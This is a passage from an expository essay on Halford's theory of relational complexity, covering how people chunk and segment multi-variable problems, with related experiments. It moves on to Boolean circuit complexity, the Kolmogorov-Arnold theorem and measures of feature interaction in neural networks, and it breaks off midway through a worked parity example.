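Familiarity with the X as a whole kept people from treating its sticks separately. The sticks were in full view, so forgetting what an X consists of does not explain the failure. This supports the idea that people who use a chunk may be unable to use its contents, and it suggests that unpacking can be difficult even when all the information is available. But the parts of an X are particular sticks, not variables that can take different values, and the problems placed little demand on people's ability to relate several things at once. People failed because they did not think of dividing the X, whereas Halford's theory is about what people cannot represent while a chunk remains whole.

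People can remember more colours if the colours come in pairs they have already learned. Working memory may hold both colours of a pair in a compressed form, or it may hold only a label that people use to retrieve the colours from long-term memory. In *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* (2018), Liqiang Huang and Edward Awh concluded that it holds a label, because learned pairs helped only when people had enough time to answer. Retrieving the colours takes an additional step, which people under time pressure could not complete.

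This result fits Halford's account well in one respect, because it separates having a chunk from having its contents ready for use. It also suggests why a temporary loss might matter in an urgent decision. But a learned pair is a memory chunk, like the word "cat", so its label is enough to recover both colours, whereas a speed is not enough to recover the distance and time behind it. People also didn't have to use a relation between the colours. The experiment therefore concerns access to the items in a chunk, and leaves open whether relations among packed variables become unavailable in the same way.

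In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and speedometers. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations had revealed gaps they had not noticed. Ratings fell much less for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence about how things work the illusion of explanatory depth.

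A person can name a device, use it and predict what it will do without being able to explain how its parts work together, which is similar to having a label without the relation behind it. The study suggests that people judge poorly whether they could unpack a concept, so they may mistake a permanent loss for a temporary one. It does not show that chunking caused the gaps in people's knowledge. Most participants had probably never known in detail how a toilet or a speedometer works, and those who had might have forgotten. The study also did not limit how many variables participants could consider at a time, so it is not evidence about working memory capacity.

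A more direct experiment could use the column test. Researchers would teach people an unfamiliar quantity that depends on two others, and let them practise until they could use it as a single variable. People could then answer some questions using only the quantity's labels, while other questions would require them to distinguish combinations that share a label. The original values would stay on the screen so that nobody had to remember them. If Halford and colleagues are right, only the second type of question should require people to unpack the chunk, so it should take longer and interfere more with another task, such as responding to a tone. A control group that learned the relation but never practised the chunk would show how much of the difficulty came from the questions themselves.

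## Segmentation: handling a relation in steps

Someone who has no suitable chunk, or who needs the information a chunk would hide, can divide the task into steps instead. Each step relates only a few variables and produces an intermediate result for a later step to use. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford and colleagues illustrate this with the proportion 4/8 = 12/24. It relates four variables, but a person can check it without relating more than three at once:

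| Step | What the person relates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 4 by 8 | 4, 8 and their ratio | 0.5 |
| Divide 12 by 24 | 12, 24 and their ratio | 0.5 |
| Compare the ratios | 0.5 and 0.5 | The proportion is true |

After the first division, the person can forget the 4 and the 8 and remember only 0.5. Like the label of a chunk, an intermediate result is safe to use only if it preserves everything the later steps need. Someone who rounds to two decimal places gets 0.33 for both 1/3 and 33/100 and wrongly concludes that they are equal.

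These three steps only test whether the proportion is true. If the 8 changes to 16, they show that the proportion is now false, but not how to restore it. Changing the 4 to 8, the 12 to 6 or the 24 to 48 would work. Each repair needs its own steps, and to find them a person has to understand how the four numbers depend on one another. According to Halford and colleagues, a person must also represent the proportion as a relation among all four variables to plan the original steps or to see why they are valid.

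Some problems with four terms are less complex than a proportion. Halford and colleagues argue that "Mother is to baby as horse is to what?" requires only one binary relation, even though it looks like a proportion. A person recognises the relation "mother of" in the first pair, then applies this intermediate result to the horse and gets "foal". The four terms constrain one another much less than in a proportion. Given 8, 4 and 27, only 13.5 completes the proportion, whereas any number below 27 completes an analogy based on "greater than".

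### Planning the steps

Carrying out the steps is often easier than finding them. The weekday problem described earlier shows this well. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1 and tomorrow as x, the same problem is

x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6

Anyone who has learned basic algebra can work out that 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, which leaves x + 2 = 6, so x = 4. The weekday version also has a solution in short steps:

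1. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday.
2. Two days after Sunday is Tuesday, so today is Tuesday.
3. Tomorrow is Wednesday.

The difficulty is in knowing where to begin, and none of these steps is harder than the arithmetic. The day before yesterday comes first in the problem, but people can work out which day that was only by counting backwards from Friday, even though the word in the problem is "after".

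Halford and colleagues attribute the load to this planning, which people can skip when they solve the familiar equation. Translating the problem into the equation doesn't avoid the load, because a person must first recognise that the two have the same structure. They accept that other strategies may be easier to plan, but still expect a substantial load. They don't count the variables in the plan, so the example illustrates their theory but doesn't test its limit of four variables.

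If planning the steps of a task requires a person to represent its structure, someone who cannot represent the structure cannot devise the steps. Halford and colleagues draw this conclusion and say that such a person needs to be taught. Schools generally have to teach children multi-digit addition, for example. Children develop counting and ordering partly by themselves, but with some understanding to guide them. They know some of the principles of counting, and their idea of an ordered set can serve as a model when they work out how to put things in order. Teachers can help with only a small share of the tasks people meet, so for most new tasks, a limit on how many variables people can relate also limits the procedures they can invent.

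This conclusion is probably too strong, because people can sometimes find an answer by trial and error. If today is Monday, the day before yesterday was Saturday, and five days later is Thursday, not Friday. If today is Tuesday, the day before yesterday was Sunday, and five days later is Friday, which is right. This only requires knowing how to check a guess, not how to get from Friday to tomorrow. The method works because there are only seven possibilities and each is easy to check. With many more possibilities, or no way to check them, the person would again need a plan based on the structure of the problem.

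### A sentence that resists segmentation

Halford and colleagues assume that people read in steps where they can and never process more at once than they need to. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" is easy to read in steps, because the reader knows who saw whom before reaching the word "met". "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" describes the same events but puts all three verbs at the end.

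The reader has five roles to fill: who slept, who met whom and who saw whom. In an appendix, Halford and colleagues count the possible ways to fill them. They assume that each verb has a different subject, that "met" and "saw" have different objects, and that nobody meets or sees themselves. There are six ways to assign the boy, the girl and the man as subjects of the three verbs. For each of these, there are three ways to assign the objects. If the boy slept, the girl met someone and the man saw someone, for instance, the possibilities are:

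- The girl met the man, and the man saw the girl.
- The girl met the man, and the man saw the boy.
- The girl met the boy, and the man saw the girl.

That makes 6 × 3 = 18 assignments in total. The rules of English grammar then eliminate all but one:

| Part of the sentence | What it establishes | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 18 |
| "the man saw" | The man did the seeing | 6 |
| "the girl the man saw" | He saw the girl | 3 |
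| "the boy the girl the man saw met" | The boy is the one somebody met | 1 |

By this point only the girl can have met the boy, and only the boy can have slept.

This analysis is a segmentation. It starts with the innermost clause and works outwards, assigning one role at a time. It also uses chunks, since "the girl the man saw" becomes a single noun phrase before the reader connects it to "met". The sentence can therefore be segmented, but English speakers generally have no strategy for processing nested clauses one after another, as Halford and colleagues point out. Someone reading from left to right meets three nouns before the first verb and has to keep them in order without knowing their roles. A reader who had learned to find the innermost clause and underline it might manage quite well.

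The meanings of the words can also make up for a missing strategy. In their 1994 experiment on sentences with up to five roles, Andrews and Halford varied whether the nouns could sensibly swap places. "The cow followed the horse" makes sense either way round, but in "The boy patted the puppy" the reader can tell immediately who did the patting. How much difficulty each extra role added depended partly on whether the nouns could swap, but more on whether the clauses were nested. Whether the nouns could swap did not affect which sentences people called incomprehensible. Meaning seems to have reduced the load without enabling readers to understand the hardest sentences.

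### Alternating between chunks and steps

People can combine the two methods by packing whatever they do not need for the current decision, making the decision, and then unpacking the chunk for the next one. Halford and colleagues describe this in answer to the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann, who doubted that young children could reduce an ordered triple to binary relations. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, there are three ways to divide the triple:

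| Division | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A versus B/C | The largest | The order of B and C |
| B versus A/C | The middle one | The order of A and C |
| C versus A/B | The smallest | The order of A and B |

A child can compare A with the chunk B/C, then unpack the chunk and compare B with C. Each comparison involves only two things. The method fails if a single decision depends on the relations among A, B and C.

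Setting apart the middle object is less straightforward than setting apart either end. An object is in the middle only because one of the others is larger and the other is smaller, so finding it seems to involve all three. Halford and colleagues class "middle" as a ternary relation that people can sometimes chunk into a binary one. They suggest that a visual display helps, because a child can scan the objects, pick out the one that matters and treat the others together as the rest.

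They also say that a child who chunks this way will be right about 67% of the time, and they consider this consistent with how well three- and four-year-olds match ordered triples without extra help. They do not derive the figure, but it matches the expected score in Goswami's lemonade experiment for a child who uses only one of the three divisions and guesses about the two packed objects.

But a child who could switch freely between all three divisions would choose the right one for each question and make no mistakes. The 67% figure therefore applies to a child who forms a chunk and never unpacks it, not to one who alternates between chunks and steps.

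Which items a person packs together also matters. To understand that a bowl of fruit contains more fruit than apples, a person has to relate the apples, the other fruit and the fruit as a whole. Halford and colleagues note that bananas, pears and so on can form one chunk, "non-apples", without affecting the comparison. Packing the apples together with the non-apples would hide the relation the person needs.

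Longer plans show the alternation more clearly. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to peg C one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, disc 3 is the largest. It can go to C only after disc 2 has gone to B, and disc 2 can go to B only after disc 1 has gone to C. These are three nested goals with a disc and a peg each, so the whole plan has six variables. Halford and colleagues reduce it to two steps with four variables each:

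1. Pack discs 1 and 2 into one chunk and their destinations into another. The plan is now to move disc 3 to C after moving the chunk 1/2 out of the way.
2. Unpack the chunks. The plan for this part is to move disc 2 to B after moving disc 1 to C.

A fourth disc adds another goal and two more variables, bringing the total to eight variables. The solver can handle this by packing more discs together and unpacking them one level at a time. The intermediate result is a goal, such as clearing discs 1 and 2 out of the way, which the solver must remember while planning how to achieve it.

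Solvers process a goal when they form it, and afterwards they only have to store it. Marcel Just and colleagues had found that the mental resources a move requires are related to the number of new goals the solver has to form, so Halford and colleagues count the variables in new goals separately. For example, at the fifth move of the four-disc puzzle, the solver has three goals with six variables. The goal of getting disc 4 to peg C has been in place since the start, so the new goals contain four variables. Halford and colleagues expect people to work on no more than one goal and one subgoal per move, and they consider this consistent with a published record of a person solving the puzzle.

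### Planning after a stroke

Andrews and colleagues used the Tower of London puzzle to test whether planning becomes harder as its steps relate more variables. They recruited 83 people with an average age of 66, all living independently. Forty had no known brain injury, 14 had frontal lobe damage from a stroke, and 29 had stroke damage in other regions. Each person could attempt up to three binary, six ternary and six quaternary problems. They saw a picture of the target arrangement and had to reach it in a set number of moves. A solution earned three points on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third.

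The table shows the percentage of available points each group earned, adjusted statistically for scores on a short test of general mental functioning.

| Group | Binary | Ternary | Quaternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stroke | 98% | 84% | 47% |
| Stroke outside the frontal lobes | 99% | 84% | 37% |
| Stroke in the frontal lobes | 91% | 68% | 30% |

All the groups found quaternary problems much harder than ternary ones. People with frontal damage did reliably worse than people without a stroke at every level of complexity. People with damage elsewhere did worse only on quaternary problems, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

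Participants also did the Latin Square Task, the grid puzzle described earlier. Their scores on it predicted their planning scores even after Andrews and colleagues controlled for the strokes and for a separate test used to assess frontal functioning. This supports the idea that planning draws on a general ability to relate variables.

The results give less support to the claim that the number of steps does not matter in itself. Across the 15 problems, accuracy had a correlation of −0.90 with the number of moves, −0.71 with relational complexity, and −0.89 with search depth, which is the number of moves a solver must consider before putting the first disk in its final place. When Andrews and colleagues combined the three measures to predict accuracy, the number of moves and search depth each explained some variation that the other measures did not, but relational complexity added nothing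 reliable.

This result is tentative because fifteen problems are very few for such an analysis, and the problems with higher complexity mostly also needed more moves. The procedure also favoured the number of moves as a predictor, because problems with more moves generally came later and testing stopped after two consecutive failures. People presumably scored nothing on long problems they never saw. The study cannot show whether people failed because one step related too many variables or because the plan was too long. A better test would compare problems with the same number of moves but different complexity.

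The time people took before their first move gives some idea of how much they planned. On problems they solved at the first attempt, they took on average about 8 seconds if the solution needed two to four moves, 15 seconds if it needed five or six, and 31 seconds if it needed seven or nine. These averages cover only the 39 people who solved a problem of every length at the first attempt.

### Where to divide a task

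Dividing a task into smaller parts helps only if each part contains the information needed for a decision. Suppose a reader wants to match the people in two short stories. In one, Ann advises Ben and Ben advises Carl. In the other, Pat advises Quinn and Quinn advises Ray. Considered alone, "Ann advises Ben" could match either statement in the second story, so Ben could correspond to Quinn or to Ray. If the reader considers both statements about Ben together, they show that he both receives and gives advice. Only Quinn does both in the second story, so Ben must correspond to Quinn. Considering "Ann advises Ben" together with an unrelated statement, such as "Dora envies Eve", would take as much effort but still leave two possible matches for Ben.

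Experiments with college students tested predictions from LISA, a computer model of analogy that has a limited working memory and matches two stories a little at a time. Students matched stories more accurately when they processed several statements together rather than individually, but only if those statements jointly placed strong constraints on the match. Accuracy also depended on which of the two stories the students worked from. Segmentation can therefore reduce accuracy, even when every step is easy, if it separates statements that people need to interpret together.

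Teachers face the same problem when they break up difficult material. They can first present its elements one at a time and later show how these interact, an approach that Sweller and two colleagues introduced in 2002. Learners then start with something they can manage, although they do not yet understand the whole. Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller tested this approach on first-year university accounting students in *Interactions between the isolated–interactive elements effect and levels of learner expertise* (2010). Students with less expertise learned more if they began with isolated elements, while those with more expertise learned more from the complete material.

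In a later accounting experiment, researchers randomly assigned 104 students to one format or the other and got the same result, but only with material that had many interacting elements. This is what one would expect if the method works by reducing the number of things a learner must relate. In another experiment, students given the format that suited their existing knowledge did better than students given one at random.

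Halford's theory plausibly explains this. Novices have few chunks, so the complete material exceeds their capacity. Students who know more can treat parts of it as single units and have enough capacity left to relate them. Teaching these students the elements separately only delays the relations they are ready to learn. But the experiments compared ways of teaching and did not control how many variables each step involved, so they support teaching beginners in steps but are not evidence that the limit is four variables.

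### Blocks, boards and paper

A physical aid can store intermediate results, and sometimes it can also replace an inference with something a person can see. The experiments in which children ordered coloured blocks, which *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes in more detail, are a good example. Children saw four pairs of blocks, with A above B, B above C, C above D and D above E. In the easier task, they started with one pair, such as B on top of C, and added the other blocks in a given order:

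1. D goes below C, because of the pair C and D.
2. A goes above B, because of the pair A and B.
3. E goes below D, because of the pair D and E.

Each decision stays visible in the tower. In the harder task, children saw only B and D and had to predict which would be higher. No pair contained both blocks, so they had to combine "B above C" with "C above D" in their heads. On this kind of inference, 11% of three- and four-year-olds succeeded, compared with 71% of six-year-olds.

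After children had placed B and D, the experimenters asked them to add C. A child who had worked out the whole order would know that C belongs between B and D. According to Halford and colleagues, 42% of the four-year-olds and 95% of the six-year-olds who had placed B and D correctly also placed C correctly. Many of the younger children had therefore probably placed B and D correctly without working out the whole order.

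A child who has built the tower can see that B is above D and doesn't have to infer it. Halford's limit does not apply to vision. The child has put all the blocks in order without ever having to represent the whole order mentally.

Paper can do the same for the weekday problem. A person can write the days in a row, starting from the day before yesterday, and put Friday five places later:

| Day before yesterday | Yesterday | Today | Tomorrow | In two days | In three days |
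|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | ? | | Friday |

Tomorrow is two places before Friday, so it is Wednesday. The person can fill in the row one entry at a time without planning the solution beforehand. The difficulty Halford and colleagues describe therefore mainly affects people working in their heads. Even on paper, a person has to think of drawing a row, and someone who has never used one this way may not.

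Many aids only store information, which helps less. The Tower of London board shows where every disk is, so solvers don't have to remember the current arrangement. Yet all three groups earned less than half of the available points on quaternary problems. The board does not show where the disks will be three moves later, and the fixed number of moves made it risky to experiment. Similarly, students interpreting graphs of cake preferences could look at the graphs and text throughout, but they still did worse when one more variable interacted. Keeping the information in view did not reduce the number of variables they had to relate.

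Written instructions can replace planning altogether. Someone who follows the steps for long division can get the right answer without knowing why the method works. But they will be stuck if a step is missing or the problem changes slightly, because working out a new step requires understanding the relation.

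## How costly many-variable functions are to chunk or segment

Like long division, any question with a yes-or-no answer that depends only on other yes-or-no facts has a step-by-step method, however many facts there are. Mathematicians call the rule that gives the answer a Boolean function and write yes as 1 and no as 0, so each fact is one bit. A person can work out any Boolean function with operations on two bits at a time, such as "and", "or" and "exactly one of the two". Each operation relates two inputs to a result, so it is a ternary relation.

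To see why this always works, take the first bit and consider what the answer would be if it were 0 and what it would be if it were 1. These are two functions of the remaining bits, and the first bit selects between them:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = (not x₁ and f(0, x₂, …, xₙ)) or (x₁ and f(1, x₂, …, xₙ))

Haaswijk, Testa and colleagues, in *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis*, call this Boole's expansion. Repeating it splits the function into smaller functions until each has only two bits and takes one operation. Each selection takes three operations. A function of three bits therefore takes at most 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 operations, a function of four bits at most 13, and a function of n bits at most 2ⁿ − 3.

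Shorter methods usually exist. The computer scientist Donald Knuth calculated the fewest operations needed for each function of four or five bits. No four-bit function needs more than seven operations and no five-bit function needs more than 12, although about 85% of five-bit functions need nine or ten. Haaswijk and colleagues did the same calculation with three-input operations, which relate four variables, counting the result, and so are just within Halford's proposed limit. Any five-bit function can be computed with at most five of these operations.

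Any Boolean function can therefore be segmented into steps that each relate at most three variables. Functions differ in how many steps they need and how much information a person has to carry between steps. The column test also measures the amount carried, because someone who has read some of the bits and will not see them again needs a label for them.

### Five functions

Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. An everyday example is a light with eight switches, each of which toggles it. Someone who knows the positions of only seven switches cannot tell whether the light is on. The reduction technique gives parity the highest complexity a relation with nine places can have, because deleting any one place leaves every possible combination of the other eight. Yet parity is very easy to segment. A person can read the bits in order and remember only one bit, which records whether the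 number of ones so far is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the running result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the light is off. This takes seven operations, the minimum for any function that depends on all eight bits.

A majority vote among five people requires a little more. Suppose a teller packs the first three votes into a chunk:

| The other two votes | No yes votes in the chunk | One | Two | Three |
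|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both no | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| One yes, one no | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Both yes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

All four columns are different, so the chunk needs four labels, fewer than the eight possible combinations of three votes. The teller has to remember the count but not who voted which way. The load grows slowly with the number of voters. With 101 voters, the teller never needs more than 52 labels, which fit in six bits.

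In a selection, address bits determine which data bit matters. For example, a shop sign might show whether the shop is open on weekday mornings, weekday afternoons, weekend mornings and weekend afternoons. These four entries are the data bits, and two address bits give the type of day and the time of day. Packing the data bits saves nothing because any two different signs differ for at least one of these times, so each of the 16 possible signs needs its own label.

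A person can find the right entry on a sign with two weekday entries and two weekend entries by making three small selections. The time of day picks one entry from each pair, and the type of day picks between those two. Each selection relates four variables, or can be divided into three two-input operations. Someone who knows the day and time before looking at the sign can just read the right entry. The advantage of starting with the address (here, the day and time) grows quickly. With ten address bits there are 1,024 data bits, or possible entries, so a person who reads the address first has to remember ten bits, while a person who reads the data first has to remember 1,024.

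The cost of checking equality also depends on the order in which the bits are read. Someone who reads all of one four-bit string before seeing the other has to remember the whole first string, which again takes 16 labels. If the strings are side by side, the person can compare one pair of bits at a time and remember only whether every pair so far has matched. That takes four comparisons and three operations to combine them.

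For a random function of eight bits, imagine tossing a coin to decide the answer for each of the 256 combinations. Packing four of the bits gives a table with 16 columns of 16 random answers. Two particular columns are the same with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, and there are 120 pairs of columns. The chance of saving even one label is therefore at most

120/65,536 ≈ 0.18%

For at least 87% of all functions, none of the 70 ways to choose four bits to pack reduces the number of labels needed. Reading the bits one at a time is no better. A person typically needs 16 labels after four bits and about 30 after five. The number falls to about 16 after six bits and four after seven, but only because the few remaining bits leave few ways for the columns to differ.

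The table compares the five functions. The figure of 117 comes from using Boole's expansion three times, which leaves eight functions of five bits. By Knuth's count, each of these takes at most 12 operations, or 96 in all. The seven selections between them take three operations each, which adds 21.

| Function | Packed bits | Labels needed | Two-input operations that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
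| Parity of eight bits | any four | 2 of 16 | 7 |
| Majority of five bits | any three | 4 of 8 | 11 |
| Selection from four data bits | the data bits | 16 of 16 | 9 |
| Equality of two four-bit strings | one string | 16 of 16 | 7 |
| Random function of eight bits | any four | almost always 16 of 16 | 117 |

Parity, equality and the random function all have eight interacting inputs, so the number of variables cannot explain why they differ so much in how hard they are to chunk or segment. A single poor chunk does not show that a function needs many operations either, since equality has one and takes no more operations than parity.

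People can also remember less by taking more steps. Someone with a written list of the roughly 128 combinations for which a random function outputs yes could compare each one, bit by bit, with the actual input. They would have to remember little more than their place in the list, but might need about 1,000 comparisons.

### Most functions are expensive

The random function is typical. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n operations. The proof only has to compare the number of functions with the number of circuits, which are sequences of operations like those above (Umans, *Circuit Lower Bounds*).

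Take n = 20. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of 20 bits, and each can have either answer, so there are 2¹·⁰⁴⁸·⁵⁷⁶ functions, where the exponent is 1,048,576. Now count the circuits with 30,000 operations. Each operation is one of 16 types, because there are 16 ways to assign an answer to the four combinations of two bits. Each of its two inputs is one of the original 20 bits or an earlier result, so there are fewer than 30,020 choices for each. That makes fewer than

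16 × 30,020² ≈ 14.4 billion

possibilities per operation, which is less than 2³⁴. The number of circuits is therefore less than 2 to the power of 34 × 30,000 = 1,020,000. Even if every circuit computed a different function, they would cover less than one in 2²⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the functions.

This count includes the same circuit again each time its operations are listed in a different order. Correcting for that raises the minimum to about 52,000 operations (2²⁰/20). At one operation per second, a person would need more than 14 hours, compared with 19 seconds for the parity of 20 bits. *Separating Circuits* (2021) also gives Oleg Lupanov's matching 1958 result that, for large n, about 2ⁿ/n operations are enough for every function. The formula is only a rough guide for small n, since for five bits it gives 6.4 operations, fewer than most functions need.

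*On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) describes Shannon's result as showing that a circuit for a typical function is hardly simpler than a list of all its answers. For a function of 20 input bits, specifying a circuit of 52,000 operations takes about 20 bits per operation, or roughly a million bits in total, which is about the length of the complete list of answers. Segmenting such a function therefore produces a set of instructions about as long as the original table.

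Shannon's argument does not identify a particular function that needs many operations, and proofs for specific functions have been much harder to find. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) reports that the best lower bound for a specific function at the time was barely above 3n operations. In November 2026 OpenAI proved a faster-than-linear lower bound for checking whether a list contains repeats. That proof was for a related kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, extended it to circuits of two-input operations. Even this task needs few operations by Shannon's standard, since the number grows only as a power of the length of the list.

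### Why useful functions may be cheaper

The functions people want to learn are probably far from typical, if only because nobody can learn a typical function from a small share of its cases. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, give the example of a telephone directory. Knowing everybody else's number does not help anyone guess the number for a new name. People do learn arbitrary facts like these, but only one by one.

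Suppose a learner sees 1,000 examples of a function of 20 bits. Each example has 20 input bits and a one-bit answer, so the examples contain 21,000 bits in total. A learner who always reaches the same conclusion from the same examples can therefore learn at most 2²¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, a negligible share of all functions of 20 bits. If the learner can also apply the conclusion quickly to new cases, there must be a fairly short procedure for computing the function, because the learner is using one.

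Many useful functions also have known procedures. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* gives the examples of multiplying and sorting, for which the number of operations grows as a power of the number of inputs rather than exponentially. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, shows that if a computer can compute a function in time that grows only as a power of the number of bits, the function divides into steps with at most three inputs each, and the number of steps also grows only as a power of the number of bits. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. What happens at each place on the tape depends only on a few nearby symbols and the state of the machine, so every moment of the computation divides into small steps.

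Poggio's result assumes that a fast procedure exists, which makes it less surprising than it may seem. It does not show that there is such a procedure for recognising a friend's face or judging a legal case. For abilities that people already have, there is at least a physical argument that one exists, because a brain performs them with a limited number of cells in a limited time. But the procedure could still have millions of steps, far too many for a person to follow deliberately.

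A function that divides into small steps may also take fewer examples to learn. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) proved limits on the errors of certain neural networks that learn such functions. Under these limits, the difficulty does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although it can for functions without this structure.

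### Sums and functions of one variable

Distances, prices and temperatures are not yes-or-no variables, but a striking theorem applies to them too. The mathematician David Hilbert had conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from functions of two. A continuous function is one without jumps. Vladimir Arnold proved Hilbert wrong, and in 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov went further, showing that addition is the only operation on more than one variable that anyone needs. According to this result, now called the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, every continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, has the form

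f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q g_q( h_1q(x₁) + h_2q(x₂) + … + h_nq(xₙ) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. The inner functions h and the outer functions g each take one number and return another. With eight variables, there are 136 inner functions, 17 outer functions and 135 additions. An addition relates three numbers and every other step relates two.

Such a form can make multiplication easier. To multiply 8 by 32, a person can write them as 2³ and 2⁵, add the exponents to get 8, and calculate 2⁸ = 256. The inner function is a logarithm, which gives the exponent, and the outer function reverses the logarithm. People used tables of logarithms for centuries to replace a long multiplication with an addition. The inner function also has a clear meaning that does not depend on the numbers being multiplied.

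Kolmogorov's general construction has no such meaning. After the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the theorem could help explain neural networks, Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* that it was irrelevant to neural networks. Their longer paper on learning gives two reasons. First, the inner functions are so irregular that a tiny change in a variable can have an erratic effect, so a learner could not generalise from one value to nearby ones. Second, the outer functions, unlike the inner ones, depend on f, and describing them takes at least as much information as describing f itself.

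Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, shows where the complexity goes in the construction. With two variables, the range of each can be divided into ten parts. The first inner function returns 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the second returns 0 to 9. Their sum is a number from 0 to 99 that identifies one of 100 small squares, and the outer function only has to list the right answer for each square. Because a continuous function cannot jump from one step to the next, there are gaps between the squares. Kolmogorov therefore used 2n + 1 shifted copies for n variables, so that every point lies inside a square in most of them. Making the result exact requires smaller and smaller steps, which make the inner functions so irregular.

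The sum is a single variable, but it has a different value for every square. With eight variables of ten parts each, it would have 100 million values, and the outer function would have to list an answer for each. Like the function μ in Hereth and Pöschel's proof, the sum reduces the number of variables but not the number of labels, so the relation remains as hard to learn or remember as before.

Kurkova replied to Girosi and Poggio that neural networks only need approximations. This technically answers both objections, because ordinary networks can approximate the inner and outer functions as closely as anyone wants. But Kurkova's estimate for one layer of the network is still m²(m + 1)ⁿ units, where m depends on the accuracy required and on how quickly f changes. This number grows exponentially with the number of variables, n.

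Later work weakened the first objection but did not remove it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a proof by Fridman that the inner functions can have limited steepness, but that they cannot be smooth if the theorem is to hold exactly for every continuous function. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, notes that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth, and derives modified versions of the theorem in which a smooth f gives a better-behaved outer function. *KAN* (2024), which introduced a type of neural network inspired by the theorem, gives a more optimistic view of practical cases, arguing that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and divide into simple parts. Multiplication is a good example, but the theorem does not support this view, since it covers all continuous functions,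 whether or not they are useful.

### Finding a cheap order of steps

An efficient procedure helps only someone who knows it, and finding one can be hard. Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) notes that working out what a given circuit does is comparatively simple, while finding the best circuit for a given purpose is generally harder. Halford and colleagues attribute the difficulty of planning steps to the number of variables a person has to relate, but finding the shortest procedure is hard even for computers, which don't share people's limit on how many variables they can relate at once.

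Haaswijk and colleagues used a computer to find the shortest sequence of three-input operations that computes each function of five bits. They grouped functions that differ only in the order of the bits or in swapping yes and no, which reduced about 4.3 billion functions to 616,126 classes. The search still took 1.3 days with 48 processes running at once, and the hardest class took nearly an hour. For six bits there are more than 200 trillion classes, too many to search this way.

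The general task is the minimum circuit size problem, which is to decide whether a circuit of a certain size can produce a given complete list of a function's answers. Jackman noted in *XOR-SE in PTIME* (March 2026) that nobody knew whether this problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (2023), gave evidence that it is by proving a version of the claim for circuits that can also query a random function.

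A person who learns from experience has an additional disadvantage, because they see only some of the answers. In 1986 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed that some functions with small circuits are impossible to learn from examples in a reasonable time. Their proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is consistent with the success of neural networks, because many kinds of function with extra structure are learnable. In a staircase function, for example, simple combinations of a few variables give partial information about the answer, and a learner can extend them one variable at a time.

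Parity has no such staircase. A person who flips eight switches at random and watches the light will find no connection between the light and any group of up to seven switches, so testing small groups gives no hint of the rule. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if there are examples for each of its small steps. If a second light showed the intermediate result after each switch, the person could work out each step from four cases.

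## Chunking the concepts of neural networks

A neural network may learn concepts that nobody designed or has a word for. Some of these may be high-arity, meaning that they are outputs or features that depend jointly on many inputs or other features, so the effect of each depends on the values of the rest. A feature is a direction or unit of internal activity that represents some property of the input. A concept can use many inputs without being high-arity. For example, a spam filter that adds one point for each suspicious word may check for thousands of words, but each word adds its point regardless of the others.

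### Measuring joint dependence

One measure of joint dependence is the Harsanyi interaction, named after the economist John Harsanyi. To calculate it for a set of inputs S, a researcher runs the network once for every subset T of S, keeping the inputs in T and replacing all the others with a neutral baseline. If v(T) is the output, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all the subsets, including the empty one and S itself. The alternating signs remove everything that smaller sets of inputs already account for.

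Take the parity of three bits, and suppose that all three are 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Bits kept | Number of subsets | Output for each | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | − | 0 |
| One | 3 | 1 | + | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | − | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | + | 1 |

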